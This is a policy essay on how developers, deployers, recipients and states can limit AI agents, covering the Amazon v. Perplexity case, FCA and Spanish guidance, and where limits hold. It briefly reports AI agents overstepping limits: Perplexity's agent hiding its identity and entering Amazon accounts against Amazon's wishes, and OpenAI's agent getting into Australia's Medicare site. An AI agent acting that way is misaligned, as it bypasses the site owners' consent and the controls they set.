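| Developer | What the model refuses, who may have an account, which actions need approval | Whether users are telling the truth, and how much work recipients have to do |
| Deployer | Permissions, spending limits and an off switch for its own agents | Changes the developer makes to the model |
| Recipient | Which requests it answers, and on what terms | Who or what sent a request, and what the same sender asked of others |
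| State | Licences, liability and bans within its territory | Most actions, unless someone records or reports them |
| States together | Common rules, and action against firms abroad | What other governments do in secret |

### What developers and deployers control

A developer has the most control when its model runs only on its own servers, because it can watch for abuse and close accounts. It loses most of that control if it publishes the model for anyone to download, since users can then retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A developer can also ban uses such as fake reviews in its terms, but a ban does little if the developer can't detect violations.

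Outsiders often can't check whether a developer's limits work. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a database of 67 agents, which researchers compiled from public documents and correspondence with developers. Fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported safety evaluations by outsiders. These figures are from early 2025 and may have improved since.

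Even a user who changes a setting may not know what it does. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports on a lawsuit by users of Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. They allege that Comet kept collecting the addresses of sites they visited after they switched off a toggle meant to stop this.

Deployers choose an agent's permissions, so they can block actions the developer allows. On 27 October 2026 Spain's data protection authority published ten recommendations for people who use agents. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the authority advises read-only access where possible, and confirmation before an agent sends, shares, deletes, pays or accepts terms. The authority also warns against tasks that combine untrusted text, private data and the ability to act, a warning similar to Meta's rule.

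The Spanish authority notes that a user's contacts and messages contain information about friends and clients who never agreed to let an AI process it, and that the user can't give permission for them. It adds that asking an agent to forget something isn't the same as deleting it from the agent's memory.

A deployer can set permissions only for agents it knows about. If an employee connects her work email to a personal agent, her employer may never find out. The Spanish authority says staff should use only assistants their organisation has authorised, but this rule works better if the organisation offers one that is good enough.

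Suppliers can also change a model after a deployer has tested it, so a school that tests its purchasing agent in September may be running it on a different model by Christmas. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the FCA, the British financial regulator, considers it good practice for firms to track such updates and plan for them.

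### Can a recipient refuse agents?

The recipient of an agent's request has the most direct control, because it can decline to answer. The main legal test of this is the case between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an optional agent that can shop for its user. Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the agent takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating Amazon's site.

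Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it wouldn't allow this. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026). Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the agent, and Amazon said it couldn't tell the agent from a human customer.

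In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity argued that a customer may access her own account and that her agent inherits her permissions, according to Search Engine Journal. It also pointed out that its servers never contact Amazon's, and compared the agent to a browser that fills in an address at checkout.

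Amazon replied that a browser doesn't decide where to click. It argued that because Perplexity's servers direct the agent, Perplexity itself enters the account and needs Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Amazon relied on an earlier case in which a company kept causing messages to go out through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. The court held the company liable.

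In March 2026, a district judge sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' accounts. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether users' agents may enter online platforms.

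The judges reasoned that the law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission, and that an agent is a tool, used in this case by the customer. They also worried that a ruling for Amazon could make criminals of ordinary customers who helped Perplexity get in. Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade them. Amazon said the agent might not pick the best price or delivery option, but as Smith notes, customers had chosen to use the agent, and it isn't clear how much they would blame Amazon for a worse experience.

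The ruling leaves recipients more power than the result suggests. The judges decided only what "access" means under the two hacking laws, and said that Amazon could still regulate entry through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September. Amazon then turned to those terms.

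Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies more on contract law, and accused the company of misleading the appeals court.

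*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's own employees had done, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in the latest ruling, issued by 1 December, the judge trimmed the lawsuit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

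For now, a recipient in those states can ban agents in its terms and try to block them, but the hacking laws may not help it against a developer whose agent works through the customer's own browser. Blocking also takes skill: Amazon's staff spent many hours building tools to detect Comet, and a village bookshop couldn't do the same. The terms are a contract with the customer, so enforcing them may mean closing a good customer's account.

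### Good and bad reasons to refuse

Amazon says agents should respect a site's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. It says Meta's Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Perplexity suspects Amazon has another reason for refusing agents, which is that they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site. Amazon also sells its own AI agents.

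A recipient that refuses agents may be protecting itself from a burden or only protecting its profits. Suppose a shop makes £2 on each kettle and another £1 from adverts that customers see on the way to the checkout. An agent's visit costs the shop 1p in computing, and the shop loses the £1 because nobody sees the adverts. But it could charge agents £1 more and let customers decide whether the convenience was worth it. If the agent checks the price 1,000 times before buying, the computing costs the shop £10, and the shop has a good reason to cap the agent's visits.

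A shop with many competitors can probably refuse agents for any reason, since customers who dislike the policy can leave. People lack that protection when they have no alternative, as with a benefits office, or when they are trying to leave. For example, a gym might let agents sign people up but insist that members phone to cancel. A state could reasonably require companies that accept orders from agents to accept cancellations and refund requests from them too, unless a company can show that agents are abusing the process.

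### What current rules actually limit

Most official rules on agents concern who may offer them and who is responsible for them. On 24 November the FCA published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026). According to The Paypers, a company whose agent makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice may need the FCA's authorisation, and can't avoid this by calling itself a technology provider. This could restrict a general assistant like Muse once it starts moving people's money.

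Senior managers at regulated firms must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of the AI used in their part of the business, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They remain responsible even if the firm bought the agent from someone else. The FCA can fine firms that break its rules, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute. Those penalties give managers a personal reason to know what their agents can do. In the joint statement in October, four British regulators also kept responsibility with whoever deploys the agent.

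The FCA hasn't decided whether banks should accept payments that an agent instructs, or payments from a digital wallet an agent controls. It asks firms to consider this themselves, along with the liabilities they might take on. They should also work out how to recognise an agent, what its user has consented to, and how that user can get help if something goes wrong. Banks can therefore refuse agents, so a customer's agent may be able to pay from one account but not another.

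The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in uses it classes as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who qualifies for benefits. Developers must build these systems so that a person can override or stop them, and deployers must assign competent people to oversee them. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

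Once it applies, that duty will cover the software an employer uses to sort applications and the AI a benefits office uses to assess claims, but generally not the agents that candidates and claimants use to submit them. This makes sense as protection against unfair decisions, but it does not reduce the number of requests.

Other official efforts have less force. Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 that advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data in advance and keep people accountable for it. The Spanish recommendations are also advice, although data protection law applies whether or not anyone follows them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology is working on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. A common method would help small recipients most, because they could refuse or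 charge agents without detecting them first. But it would work only on agents whose developers adopted it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is even weaker. Six technology companies agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the agreement, and it doesn't bind any other developer. An auditor might still discover faults that a company had missed or ignored.

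None of these measures limits how many requests agents may send, so a court or funder that is short of staff has to set its own fees, quotas or forms.

Governments can do more together, because agents cross borders easily. OpenAI's agent got into the Australian Medicare site in June, but Australia did not hear about it until September. Two governments could agree that a company must report such an incident within days, whichever country it happened in. Courts can sometimes reach foreign companies without a treaty. *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a New York judge largely refused to excuse Oxylabs, a Lithuania-based company, from a lawsuit over collecting data from Reddit. That case concerns bulk copying rather than agents, and legal action helps only a victim who can identify the company and afford to sue.

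### Does a limit just move the use elsewhere?

Limits that protect whoever sets them work even when others set none, so they avoid the main objection to one party setting a limit, which is that people will go to another. The school that stops its agent from editing suppliers' bank details protects its own £60,000, whatever other schools do.

The objection is much stronger for limits that protect third parties. Suppose a developer stops its agent from sending messages in bulk, and that 10,000 customers had been using it for this, 9,000 of them honest and 1,000 running scams. If 10% of the honest customers and 80% of the scammers switch to a rival, only 17% of these customers have moved, but 80% of the scamming continues. If the rival's fewer safeguards let each scammer send a quarter more messages, there is as much scamming as before, and the 8,100 honest customers who stayed have lost a useful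 tool.

Even if every company adopted the same limit, people could turn to open models, which anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. So a developer that withholds a new capability may delay its spread by only about four months. In the earlier example of a program with 300 flaws, the owner could repair about 170 of them in that time.

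The four-month delay is a rough guide to general ability, and open models may take more or less time to match a particular skill. Large models also need expensive computers, but these can be rented. Older capabilities have no delay, since anyone can already download a model that writes a passable complaint or cover letter. A developer that blocked its own model from writing them would barely reduce the number that courts and employers receive.

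A limit can still hold if the action needs something that people can't easily get elsewhere.

| Use | What it needs | Who can limit it | Main way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suing in bulk | A judge's decision | The court | Filing in another court |
| Claiming benefits | A payment from the state | The benefits office | A false identity |
| Paying a supplier | An account with money in it | The bank | A wallet outside the banks |
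| Ordering synthetic DNA | Equipment that makes it | All the manufacturers | Buying the equipment |
| Tracking someone | Records of where they have been | Whoever holds the records | Buying similar records |
| Attacking a computer system | A flaw in the system | The owner, by repairing it | Finding another flaw |

Limits on lawsuits and benefit claims are the most reliable. Only a court can give an enforceable judgment, so it can limit claims regardless of which model wrote them or where that model runs. A court that charges bulk filers doesn't need other courts to do the same, unless filers can choose between them.

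The limit on DNA orders has to cover every manufacturer. If nine out of ten check their orders, a buyer who wants to avoid a check only has to find the tenth. Dangerous buyers have the most reason to look for it, so this limit needs a law, preferably the same one in every country that exports DNA.

To limit the tracking of people, it is better to restrict access to the records than to restrict the agents. If police need a warrant to search a camera company's records, they can't avoid that requirement by switching to an open model. But they can avoid it if a data broker sells much the same information without a warrant, so the requirement should cover all similar records.

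Attacks on computer systems are the hardest to prevent this way, since any unrepaired flaw will do.

A limit set by one recipient can also push requests onto others. If one grant funder limits applications, researchers may apply to other funders instead. The first funder's reviewers still have fewer proposals to read, but funders that want to reduce the total number have to agree on a limit.

### Where to put the limit

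The following steps help to find the place where a limit is hardest to avoid.

1. List everything the action needs, such as an account, a delivery or somebody's decision.
2. Choose whichever is hardest to replace, and have the people who control it set the limit. If several suppliers control it, bind them all.
3. Check that they can apply the limit with the information they have.
4. If they would profit from refusing honest requests, have somebody else set the conditions.
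5. If everything the action needs is easy to replace, protect the likely targets and use developers' limits to gain time.

Restaurants can impose a limit on the diner with ten bookings because only they have the tables he needs. A booking service could limit him to one table an evening, but he could get three tables by using three services. If each restaurant took a £10 deposit and returned it to people who turn up, he would lose £90 on the nine tables he abandons. The deposit works even though no restaurant knows about his other bookings. A restaurant that asks for a deposit when its neighbours don't may lose honest customers too, so restaurants may prefer a booking service that requires one everywhere on busy evenings.
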